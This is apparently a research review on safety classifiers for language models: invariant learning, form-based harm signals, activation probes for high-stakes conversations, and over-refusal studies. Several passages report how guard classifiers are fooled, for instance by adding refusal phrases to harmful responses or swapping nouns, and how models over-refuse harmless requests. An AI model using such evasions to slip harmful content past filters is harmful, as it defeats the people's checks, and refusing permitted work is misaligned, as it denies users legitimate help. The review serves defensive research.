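Given some technical assumptions, they prove that their method finds the invariant features if both conditions hold and can fail if either doesn't. In one experiment, models recognised smiles in photographs of celebrities, and smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. Ordinary training gave a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. Using one annotation as $Z$ made no difference, but using seven, such as "young" and "eyeglasses", raised the accuracy to 67.3%. A method given each person's gender reached 75.0%.

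For a safety classifier, $Z$ might be the date of a conversation or the app in which it took place. Whether the company later banned the user would not work as $Z$, because a ban is a consequence of harmful requests and so gives information about the label. The app may be a better choice than the date, though an app for nurses is already close to a domain label for medicine.

### Inferring the groups from the data

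Other methods try to recover the groups from the training data alone. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) describes the usual approach. A first model, trained normally, tends to learn easy shortcuts. It mostly misclassifies examples where those shortcuts fail, and a second model gives these examples more weight. If the first model learned to treat chemical terms as signs of harm, its mistakes would include harmless chemistry homework and harmful requests in plain language.

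EIIL similarly starts from a reference classifier and looks for the division of the data in which that classifier's features are least stable (*Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, 2023). Both approaches assume that the first model relied on shortcuts rather than the features that matter.

The best results without any group labels seem to support this assumption. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) trains two classifiers on separate halves of the data. During training, each one's labels gradually change to match the other's confident mistakes, which makes both rely increasingly on shortcuts. Examples that either classifier gets wrong form one group, and the rest form the other. On two image and two text datasets, a model trained with these groups averaged 80.4% accuracy in its worst group, compared with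 80.6% with human group labels and 67.3% without group labels.

The dataset closest to safety filtering was CivilComments, a collection of online comments that people rated for toxicity. The inferred groups gave 72.2% on it, close to the 73.8% from human labels. But when Pezeshki and colleagues used a different training method that takes equal numbers of examples from each group, the inferred groups gave only 44.6%, well below the 65.4% without group labels.

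Pezeshki and colleagues accept the impossibility result and show where their method fails. On coloured digits, it did well when shape was invariant. When colour was invariant, it reached 40% and 57% accuracy in two versions of the test, where a model using only colour would have reached 75% and 85%. The method treats whatever is easiest to learn as the shortcut. That assumption may be reasonable for a safety classifier that overreacts to alarming words. But some reliable signs of harm, such as an explicit request for a nerve agent, are also easy to learn, and the method could train the classifier to ignore them.

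Real data may also contain several shortcuts at once. Chen, Xiong and colleagues show in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) that dividing such data into two groups can expose the strongest shortcut but leave a weaker one looking stable. They also require labels to occur in the same proportions in every group. EIIL's groups failed this requirement on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the ratio between two labels was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

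Later work replaces the missing labels with other assumptions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, look for a substitute for $Z$ within the input, using features that are independent of the label. They have to assume that such features exist, that they expose every spurious feature, and that independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than coincidence. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, find the same obstacle for graph data, such as molecules. Among other things, they require that the same kind of feature, invariant or spurious, be the stronger one in every environment. This requirement alone doesn't resolve the example with two accounts, because under either account hiding the purpose is the stronger sign of harm in both domains. Their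 method also needs a first model that picks up the spurious features.

Some recent methods still use group labels at a later stage. *ProME* (2026) builds its groups without labels for the training data but uses labelled validation data to correct the classifier and choose between versions.

Even full environment labels may not be enough to identify the invariant features. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these features can remain unidentifiable with unlimited data if the spurious ones behave alike in every environment. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. This could matter for training data like McKenzie and colleagues', which came from a single model. If that model tended to write longer sentences about high-stakes situations whatever the topic, sentence length would look like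 as reliable a signal as the stakes themselves. Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which exhaustive search would find the invariant feature but no fast algorithm could, though this result depends on an unproven assumption about computational difficulty.

### A common structure of risk

An optimist could reply that a safety classifier doesn't need to recognise the domain if the same things make a text risky everywhere. If $S$ stands for the features that the classifier uses and $D$ for the domain, the claim is

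$$P(\text{harm} \mid S, D) = P(\text{harm} \mid S)$$

The domain then adds nothing to the estimate of harm once the features are known. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves a general result of this kind. If the process that turns causes into a label is the same in every environment, so is the probability of the label given all its direct causes.

The relevant features might be that the answer could lead to someone's death, that nobody could reverse the damage, and that the user couldn't easily manage without the answer. Suppose 30% of medical questions and 2% of cookery questions have a combination of features that calls for a flag. The classifier would flag medical questions 28 percentage points more often without ever identifying them as medical. This is consistent with the limit on flag rates, because the distance between the domains would be at least 0.28. It would be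 emergent domain sensitivity in the full sense, and it might extend to the example of the children on the pond ice.

For this to work, the features have to capture everything that makes a text harmful. They don't for the masked questions about ibuprofen and flour, which have the same structure but different risks. The features must also determine how much damage a miss would do, or the classifier will need different thresholds for texts that have the same features. Finally, the classifier must be able to extract the features in an unfamiliar domain, which is hard if, for example, it hasn't learned that a particular solvent is poisonous.

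The label "harmful" must also mean the same thing in every domain. OpenAI's policy restricts practical help with growing a virus, but nobody would restrict the same kind of help with growing a sourdough starter. If the policy refers to viruses by name, the label depends on the domain by design, but if it refers to the number of people who could die, harmful requests in different domains could at least share a common structure.

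Finally, training has to make the classifier rely on these features rather than on shortcuts that work equally well on the training data. The classifier could miss a common structure of risk even if one exists, because pooled examples alone don't show which features will remain reliable. Fixes such as giving more weight to difficult examples haven't closed the gap on kinds of harm that were missing from the training data.

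## Can the form of a text alone show that it is risky?

If the same structures signal risk in every domain, a classifier should be able to learn them from texts without topic words. No published study seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could do so fairly simply by collecting harmful and harmless texts from several domains, masking the words that reveal the subject, training a classifier on what remains and measuring its recall in each domain. They could mask the words with Halvani and Graner's method or with one of two from *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025). One of those two replaces every word except function words, such as "the" and "of", with a placeholder, and the other replaces each word with its part of speech.

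The closest attempt in security, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), aims to find instructions that an attacker has slipped into a document, not to judge whether the whole document is risky. It proposes nine measures of style, including average sentence length and the share of function words. The method looks for a break in style between stretches of 50 tokens, so it would miss a dangerous text written in one style throughout. One of the nine measures also counts verbs from a list of commands typical of attacks, which measures vocabulary rather than structure.

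The form of a text carries information about where it comes from. In *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019), a classifier distinguished sentences from science fiction, philosophy and gothic novels with 86% accuracy, and still reached 75% when placeholders replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. But if the test set kept the proportions of the three collections, always guessing science fiction would have been right about 64% of the time.

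Masked text can still reveal its topic. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, cites a study of Greek in which four of ten frequent function words varied significantly with topic. If a structural classifier did well, researchers would still need to check that it hadn't just inferred the topic from the words left unmasked.

### Harmful requests with harmless nouns

The most informative experiment on form keeps a sentence's structure and changes its topic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that classify a prompt as malicious or benign from a language model's activations at the last token. The models came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had 4 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes correctly classified more than 98%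 of new prompts from the same two collections.

The probes did far worse on new collections of prompts. Wang and colleagues trained them on harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and on one of two malicious sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. They then tested the probes on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. Depending on the model and the training set, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of the AdvBench prompts. Larger models gave no clear advantage. The main problem was missed harmful prompts, since the probes were right 79% to 95% of the time on Dolly, a new set of harmless prompts.

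Accuracy at one threshold can exaggerate such a failure, since scores may shift on new data and a lower threshold may recover some of the misses. But a shift in scores is unlikely to explain all of it. One probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and about 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts, so it gave its highest scores to harmless prompts.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a much simpler classifier, naive Bayes, on the same collections. It used counts of words and short word sequences, and its accuracy on prompts from the collections it was trained on was between 84% and 100%, usually more than 95%. The collections are therefore easy to separate by their wording, so a probe's high accuracy on them is poor evidence that it recognises harm, although this result doesn't show that the probes relied on the same words.

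The next experiment was more direct. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts by replacing dangerous terms with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct verdict on the new prompts was "benign", but the probes gave it for only 8% to 37% of them. (One table caption in the paper states that accuracy stayed high, but the figures show the opposite.) GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their sentence form, and accuracy recovered. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for probes trained with Alpaca:

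| Source of prompts | Model | Harmful original | Harmless, same form | Harmless, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Gemma 3, 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| | Qwen2.5, 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| HarmBench | Gemma 3, 4B | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| | Qwen2.5, 14B | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Two other types of classifier trained on the Gemma activations did no better, scoring 23% to 30% on the harmless prompts that kept the old form. Vocabulary also affected the probes. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in "killing" a computer process.

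### What the training data left out

These results show that form can dominate how a classifier labels a text. They are weaker evidence that probes can't learn anything better, because little in the training data required it. The harmless examples came only from Alpaca or Dolly, with no added requests that shared the form of the malicious ones. If nearly every training prompt with a certain form is malicious, a probe can rely on form, ignore the noun, and lose almost no accuracy on those prompts. Adding "How to make a bread" to the harmless examples might have changed the result considerably. McKenzie and colleagues, for instance, trained their high-stakes probes on pairs of situations on the same topic.

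Wang and colleagues also asked the same models directly whether a prompt was malicious. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in two harmful and two harmless collections, so they could evidently use the meaning of a request, even if the probes did not. However, this test didn't include the "bread" versions, so it doesn't show whether the models would have judged those correctly.

The rewriting adds some uncertainty. GPT-4o had instructions to replace dangerous words with harmless ones that sounded or looked similar, such as "book" for "bomb", and some of the resulting prompts may have been odd enough to confuse a probe for reasons other than their form. The paraphrases changed words as well as sentence structure, and they may have moved the prompts closer to the style of the harmless collections. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have been a useful control.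 If the probes had then classified them as benign, the case for form would be much stronger.

### When only the noun differs

A later study used pairs of prompts, one harmless and one unsafe, that differed only in the target noun. As with the questions about ibuprofen and flour, a classifier that uses only sentence structure can't tell the two prompts apart. Its recall on the pairs therefore equals its false positive rate, which is no better than guessing.

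Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, studied why language models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. They first measured attention, the weights with which a model draws on earlier tokens, at the end of each prompt. Attention to nouns was lowest for harmless but alarming prompts, and it separated them most clearly from both ordinary and unsafe ones. Attention to verbs and most other words overlapped much more between the groups. They then used matched pairs of prompts to find attention heads, small components of the model, that reacted more strongly to the harmless noun in a pair than to the unsafe one. Weakening these heads helped reduce needless refusals.

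This fits the idea that a model needs the noun to resolve an ambiguous sentence. But attention is only an indirect sign of what drives a decision, and simply increasing attention to nouns did not solve the problem. The result also comes from models that generate answers, not from safety classifiers, so it can't show how a classifier would treat the pairs.

Form may still be one of several things a model represents about a request. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes internal safety features that differ in what someone wants to do (such as distribute or disclose something), in the type of content, and in how the request is framed, for example as a direct command or a story. A classifier could combine the framing with the other two instead of relying on form alone.

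### The style of the answer

A response gives a classifier more information than a prompt does. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), almost all of the best classifier's improvement from further training came from seeing the response. But that classifier had trained on prompts and responses together, and one trained on prompts alone might have depended less on the response.

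Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, came closest to building a classifier based on the form of responses, although that wasn't their aim. They trained a detector on weighted counts of words and phrases in small language models' answers to harmful requests. None of the 50 phrases that counted most towards "harmful" named a harm, and 32% were typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". Refusal phrases and academic words such as "therefore" counted towards "safe".

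The detector was not very good, with an AUROC of 0.70 on answers from distilgpt2, a small model with weak safety training, and 0.67 on answers from Gemma. Only about 2% of the Gemma answers were harmful, and their scores overlapped heavily with those of the harmless answers. Three of the 16 harmful distilgpt2 answers contained at least one of the typical instruction phrases, as did one of the four harmful Gemma answers. The detector also wrongly flagged a refusal that listed sources of help, because the list looked like instructions.

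The sample is tiny, and the labels may have influenced what the detector learned. They came from automatic rules, and one rule looked for harmful or instruction-like behaviour, so an instructional style could make an answer count as harmful. The style also didn't carry over reliably between models. A detector trained on a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.95 on a larger Qwen model but only 0.52 on Gemma, which is close to chance.

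### Refusals that look safe

Refusal seems a more promising structural feature. It means the same thing in every domain, and a model that really refuses gives no dangerous help. But a response can use the language of refusal and still contain harmful content.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that popular training data contain almost no refusals labeled "harmful". WildGuardMix, a dataset for training safety classifiers, has 21,286 responses to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful", so a classifier that treats every refusal as safe makes no mistakes on them. In GR-Train, a second dataset, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". This is partly because developers often use models with safety training to write the harmless responses, which are usually refusals, and models without it to write the harmful ones.

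To see whether classifiers had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues added refusal language to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. They counted how often a correct verdict of "harmful" changed to "unharmful" for at least one of three refusal expressions, and did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal. Five of the nine classifiers they tested had known training data:

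| Classifier | Training data | Harmful responses caught | Lost after refusal language | Lost after other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard, 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning, 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

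Of the harmful responses in the test set, WildGuard initially caught 67.4%, but it still caught only about 30% whichever refusal expression was added. The effect also appeared in Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public. Smaller versions of a classifier were generally more vulnerable than larger ones.

Refusal language reduced the performance of the two classifiers trained on Aegis2 data barely more than other sentences did. Its developers had added 5,200 safe responses that did more than refuse, for instance by explaining the danger or offering a different kind of help. This suggests that varied training data can weaken the shortcut. However, the classifiers also differ in other ways, so a better test would train the same model with and without the added responses.

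Feng and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining by switching off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the internal components in seven classifiers. The average loss after refusal language fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The classifiers' overall performance on unmodified responses barely changed, and the five that also report refusals still recognised them about as well as before. So a classifier can recognise a refusal without treating it as proof that the response is safe.

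### Training on reasons instead of refusals

A fixed form of response can also distort what a language model learns about requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety-training dataset into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons that followed. They then trained models on different versions of the same 256 responses, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Their tests included harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and harmless requests with alarming words, which it should answer. These are the shares of requests that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered:

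| Safety responses in training | Harmless (XSTest) | Harmless (OKTest) | Harmful (AdvBench) | Harmful (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Neutral opening and reasons | 44% | 46% | 2% | 4% |
| Varied refusal sentences and reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |

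The neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", has nothing to do with safety, yet it did almost as much damage as the refusal sentence. A repeated opening seems to be enough for the model to associate superficial features of harmful prompts with a standard reaction. Removing the opening made the model much more willing to answer harmless requests, with at most a small increase in harmful answers.

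In another test, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to responses to requests that contained one chosen word. When they chose "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word, down from 88%. When they chose a different word, it still answered 88% to 90% of them. Choosing "money" reduced the share of harmless "money" requests the model answered from 60% to 36%, but choosing any of the other words also reduced it to 42%, so most of the drop was not specific to "money".

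The models in this study wrote answers, whereas many safety classifiers output only a short label. These labels are even more uniform than stock refusals, so training on them might encourage shortcuts in the same way. If so, training a classifier to name what is dangerous about a request could help. But GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was still vulnerable to refusal language, so explanations don't reliably prevent shortcuts.

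### What matched data leave behind

Training a structural classifier on harmless examples in every form that harmful ones take would remove the useful signals along with the accidental ones. Better-matched data is therefore not an adequate answer to these failures, even if poor matching caused them.

The limit on flag rates in two domains applies equally to harmful and harmless texts. If $P_H$ and $P_B$ are the distributions of structures among harmful and harmless texts, then any classifier that uses only structure satisfies

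$$\text{recall} - \text{false positive rate} \le d_{TV}(P_H, P_B)$$

If every harmful text has a harmless counterpart with the same structure, the distance is zero. Structure alone then can't separate harmful from harmless texts in those data, though it might help in real conversations. A developer who wants to keep a structural signal must decide which differences in form are typical of harmful requests in general and which result from how the examples were collected. Pooled examples alone can't show which are which, because the impossibility result for shortcuts also applies here.

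*HaloGuard 1.0* uses matching on a large scale. It generates each harmful prompt and its harmless twin in a single step, and varies form separately from subject. The same subject can appear as a direct request, a role-play or a hypothetical question, and the prompt can call for an overview, steps or technical detail. But the matching is incomplete, because some of the most dangerous subjects appear in all of these forms, while a sensitive but harmless subject may appear only as a direct request for an overview. A request for steps could therefore still be a sign of harm in the training data.

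The developers report that, on seven public test sets, the smaller version had an average false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. These are good results for a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters, but they don't isolate the effect of the pairs. They support matching as a way to make a classifier use meaning, but they don't show that structure alone is useful, because the classifier read the full text.

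### How specific is the answer?

Specificity may be the structural signal most likely to remain useful when the harmful and harmless texts being compared are more closely matched. Whatever the subject, a vague answer is usually less useful to someone planning harm than one with quantities, temperatures and an order of steps. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reproduces StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring scheme in which a grader records whether a response refuses and rates from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific it is. The grader does not need to name a domain to do this.

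But the scheme starts from a prompt already known to be forbidden. For ordinary requests, specificity is usually a sign of a good answer, and a bread recipe with exact weights and baking times would score very high. Specificity measures how much a response helps, so the classifier still has to identify what the response helps someone do.

Some grading scales require that knowledge. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) defines a low level of harm partly by whether information is "not actionable toward the harmful goal", so a grader must identify the goal to apply the scale. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) similarly rates how specific and actionable any *harmful* content is. It then counts how many of 520 answers to AdvBench prompts are not refusals and reach a threshold for specificity. At the main threshold, the grader found no actionable content in any response that it had classed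 as a refusal. This is weak evidence that refusals are safe, because the same grader made both judgements and may have made them consistent with each other.

It also helps to separate a plan's structure from its content. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a scheme for labelling the reasoning that models write before they answer, has separate labels for dividing a harmful task into phases or steps and for supplying the knowledge that fills them. A classifier that counts steps would overestimate the risk of a numbered list of empty headings, which gives little practical help, and underestimate the risk of a single sentence with the right quantity, which may give a lot.

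Even so, specificity could be useful alongside other evidence. Suppose 80% of harmful responses and 40% of harmless ones are highly specific (these figures are invented). The odds that an exchange is harmful then double if the response is highly specific. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, the probability rises only from 0.1% to 0.2%. But if the subject and the request already suggest a 5% chance of harm, it rises to about 9.5%, which could change the decision in a domain with a moderately strict threshold. The real ratio between the two rates is unknown, because these rubrics grade only responses to requests that are assumed to be harmful. Measuring it would require rating ordinary answers in the same way, including answers about medicine, cookery and other subjects where users often need specific advice.

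## Do a language model's internal states carry a general signal of high stakes?

When harmful and harmless texts are well matched, a classifier can learn little about risk from their form. A language model's activations for those texts may contain much more information, such as that ibuprofen is a drug and that too much of it injures people. If the activations also contain a general signal of high stakes, a probe could detect it in any domain without a list of domains. An operator could then apply stricter rules wherever the probe's score is high, much as OpenAI's filter does wherever its topical classifier finds biology. This is probably the strongest case for detecting high-risk domains without labels.

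### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.3-70B, which McKenzie and colleagues used for their main experiments, has 80 layers and 8,192 activations per token at each layer.

A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. It then has to pool the token scores into a single score for the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of doing this. Using only the last token worked poorly throughout, and methods that took every token into account generally did better than taking the highest score. They mostly used an "attention probe", which learns two sets of weights. One set, $\theta_v$, measures how high-stakes a token looks, and the other, $\theta_q$, determines how much the token counts:

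$$f = \sum_s w_s\,(a_s \cdot \theta_v), \qquad w_s = \frac{e^{a_s \cdot \theta_q}}{\sum_t e^{a_t \cdot \theta_q}}$$

Here $a_s$ stands for the activations of token $s$. A logistic function turns $f$ into a score between 0 and 1. In one test prompt, the word "jammer" had the highest stakes value, but "research" and "purposes" had more weight in the score, so the probe classified the text as low-stakes.

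Applying a probe takes only about 16,000 operations per token because the model has already computed the activations, while a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion. The probe uses the same weights for every text, so it can work across domains only if high stakes shift the activations in a similar direction in all of them. A general signal here means such a shared shift.

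### Training data that separates stakes from topic

McKenzie and colleagues call an interaction high-stakes if the model's output or actions could have serious real-world consequences. The definition doesn't require anyone to intend harm, so it covers ordinary requests for medical advice as well as the question about children on the pond ice.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes texts, the results relied too much on particular words. They therefore started from pairs of situations that shared a topic. Between pairs, they varied the topic (44 in all), the people involved and the reason for the stakes, such as permanent harm or financial loss. GPT-4o then wrote two messages for each pair, making them as similar as possible. The messages were in four languages and four tones, and varied in length and style.

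GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages with a rating between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8. They also removed messages dominated by telltale words such as "minor" and "trivial", which left about 8,000. The filtering may not have removed enough of these word cues, since a classifier that only counted words labelled 88.9% of the training data correctly.

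They trained the probes on layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

### Results on six outside datasets

The probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on new synthetic messages. The harder test used six datasets from other sources:

| Dataset | Content | Test texts | Extra examples for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with harmful requests | 2,984 | Yes |
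| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 | Yes |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | Yes |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | Yes |
| Mental Health | Posts on social media | 540 | No |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 1,513 | No |

The attention probe's mean AUROC was 0.916. Although it was trained on text written by GPT-4o, it reached 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF and 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, where people wrote the prompts. Similar probes reached 0.887 on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse on the six datasets, so the probes had learned more than the vocabulary of the training messages.

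McKenzie and colleagues also compared the probes with language models that they had fine-tuned on the same data or only prompted for a verdict. The probes outperformed all the models with 1 billion parameters and roughly matched those with 8 to 12 billion. The best baseline was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to judge whether a conversation was high-stakes. The paper gives two averages for it, 0.929 and 0.970. If the higher one is right, the probe ranks a low-stakes text above a high-stakes one almost three times as often as the model does. A linear score from one layer would then miss much of what the model can infer about stakes.

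At a false positive rate of 1%, the best language-model baseline caught 55% of high-stakes cases, compared with 43% for the best probe. For illustration, suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 43 of them and raise 99 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither method should block users on its own. They suggest using a probe as a first filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable and recall is much higher.

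### A few local examples and a second check

The probes improved noticeably with training examples from the setting where they would be used. McKenzie and colleagues continued training the probes on small, balanced samples from the four datasets that had development examples. Just 32 examples helped, and with larger samples the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 of these examples, probes also trained on the synthetic data did better than probes trained on the examples alone.

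These examples need labels for stakes but not for domain. However, someone must first notice that the classifier is being used in a new domain and collect examples from it. The approach therefore solves the problem of a known domain with little data, which is easier than the problem of a domain nobody thought of.

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a slower language model. The probe scores every text, and the language model checks only those with probe scores closest to the median. For those texts, the final score is the average of the two scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, checking 40% of the texts gave about the same result as checking all of them. Some combinations did better than either part alone, even where the language model was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No combination did better than the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

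Choosing texts near the median score works in this experiment because half of the test texts were high-stakes, so the median lies roughly where the two groups meet. If only one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the median conversation would almost certainly be harmless, and checking those with similar scores would waste most of the effort. McKenzie and colleagues say that a real system would look very different. It would more likely send on the texts with the highest scores for further checking.

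### The missing test on an unseen domain

The results are good evidence that a probe can transfer from synthetic messages to real ones, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a domain missing from its training data. The 44 training topics include medicine, law, finance, cybersecurity, cooking and pets, so the training data probably covered most subjects in the test sets.

McKenzie and colleagues tested how well probes generalise within the synthetic data. They trained probes on one language, length, tone or style and tested them on the others, and none of these changes affected accuracy much. They didn't run this test across topics.

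Tool use and psychological harm are the nearest things to unseen domains because, according to a note, the synthetic data excluded them. Tool use is more a way of interacting than a subject, and the ToolACE conversations cover subjects from share prices to travel. Psychological harm is closer to a real domain, and the probes did worst relative to the baselines on the Mental Health dataset. Every language-model baseline beat them there, with one small exception.

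The missing topic alone doesn't seem to explain the probes' weaker performance, because the fine-tuned baselines learned from the same synthetic messages and still did better. The training data also included messages in a vulnerable tone and situations involving emotional vulnerability, so the subject wasn't entirely new. McKenzie and colleagues say they don't know the reason, though they point to false alarms on very short posts such as "What's the schedule?" and on long posts about depression. Because this is a single noisy dataset, the result doesn't establish how probes behave in unseen domains generally.

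The labels also make the task easier than it would be in practice. The test sets exclude ambiguous texts, which a classifier would most often get wrong. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could do well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. When the researchers labelled samples themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o on about 87% of them and with each other on about 78%. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% with each other, partly because many of its prompts require knowledge of a particular culture.

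The probe also erred on some simple prompts. It classified a question about taking a food delivery out through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. A request for a harmless travel itinerary lowered the score of a harmful request that followed it.

### Do different kinds of harm share a mechanism?

A general signal would be more plausible if language models handled different kinds of harm in the same way internally. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that they do when they write harmful answers. The researchers took harmful answers from a model whose safety training they had bypassed and estimated how much each of its weights contributed to them. The estimate for a weight $W$ is

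$$I = W\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

where $L$ is low if the model finds the harmful answer likely. A negative value means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues set the most negative weights to zero, except those that were also important for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, while most other abilities changed little. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

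To test whether different kinds of harm share these weights, the researchers selected weights using only one kind, such as malware, then removed them and measured another kind, such as hate speech. They excluded training prompts that belonged to both kinds. Removing the weights substantially reduced the other kind of harm in almost every combination.

This sharing doesn't seem to extend to detection. After the weights were removed, the models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones and explain what was wrong with them. Orgad and colleagues found largely separate sets of weights behind detection, explanation and refusal. So the fact that a model uses the same weights to write about malware and hate speech is no reason to expect that it uses the same weights to recognise them. It might, but showing this would require repeating the cross-harm test for detection.

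A probe that reads activations while the model is writing might benefit more directly from the shared weights, because the model is using them at that moment. This is speculative, since Orgad and colleagues studied weights and not activations. Any benefit would also be limited to harmful answers, and the model may not use those weights when it gives a wrong dose of ibuprofen by mistake.

### When the ranking transfers but the threshold doesn't

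Questions that can't be answered as asked are a useful comparison because, like high-stakes ones, they occur in many domains and call for the same reaction in all of them. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the internal states of six language models to detect such questions. They used two datasets for each of three reasons a question may be unanswerable: a maths problem omits a quantity, a passage omits the answer, or nobody knows the answer.

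Within a single dataset, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. They also transferred well between datasets with the same kind of missing information, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 for the two maths datasets and 0.77 to 0.90 for the two sets of passages. Transfer between datasets with different kinds was unreliable and depended heavily on the model and layer. Probes trained on SelfAware, a dataset of questions that nobody can answer, scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on one of the maths datasets.

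Differences in vocabulary caused part of that failure. The unanswerable and answerable questions in SelfAware come from different sources, and a classifier based on word statistics separates them with an AUROC of 0.94. Kamiński and colleagues therefore predicted each question's activations from its words, subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the remainder. Transfer from SelfAware to the maths dataset improved in all six models, to between 0.53 and 0.80. Removing an easy clue can evidently make a probe more general, but the results still varied too much to show whether the different kinds of unanswerable question share a signal.

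The most useful result for safety classifiers is that a threshold set on some domains can fail on another. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on all but one domain, set a threshold on those same domains and applied it to the one left out. In the two models they analysed most closely, the classifier flagged 94% to 99% of the maths questions and none of the questions in SQuAD, one of the passage-based datasets. Half of the questions in each dataset were answerable, so the threshold failed in both. But the probes ranked questions better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

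A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let the activations for a text in domain $d$ be $h = m_d + t\,u_d$, where $m_d$ is the average for the domain, $t$ is how far the text's stakes lie above or below that average, and $u_d$ is the direction in which stakes shift the activations there. A probe with weights $\theta$ gives the score

$$\theta \cdot h = \theta \cdot m_d + t\,(\theta \cdot u_d)$$

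The first term is the same for every text in the domain, so only the second term affects how those texts rank against each other. If the first term is large, it can push all of the domain's scores above or below a common threshold. Kamiński and colleagues' findings fit this pattern, though they studied unanswerability rather than stakes.

Label-free detection therefore requires scores that are comparable between domains, as well as a good AUROC in each new domain. Otherwise, the operator will need a separate threshold for each domain, and a domain label to choose the right one. McKenzie and colleagues' probes may also have this problem, since the relation between score and actual stakes varied considerably between their datasets.

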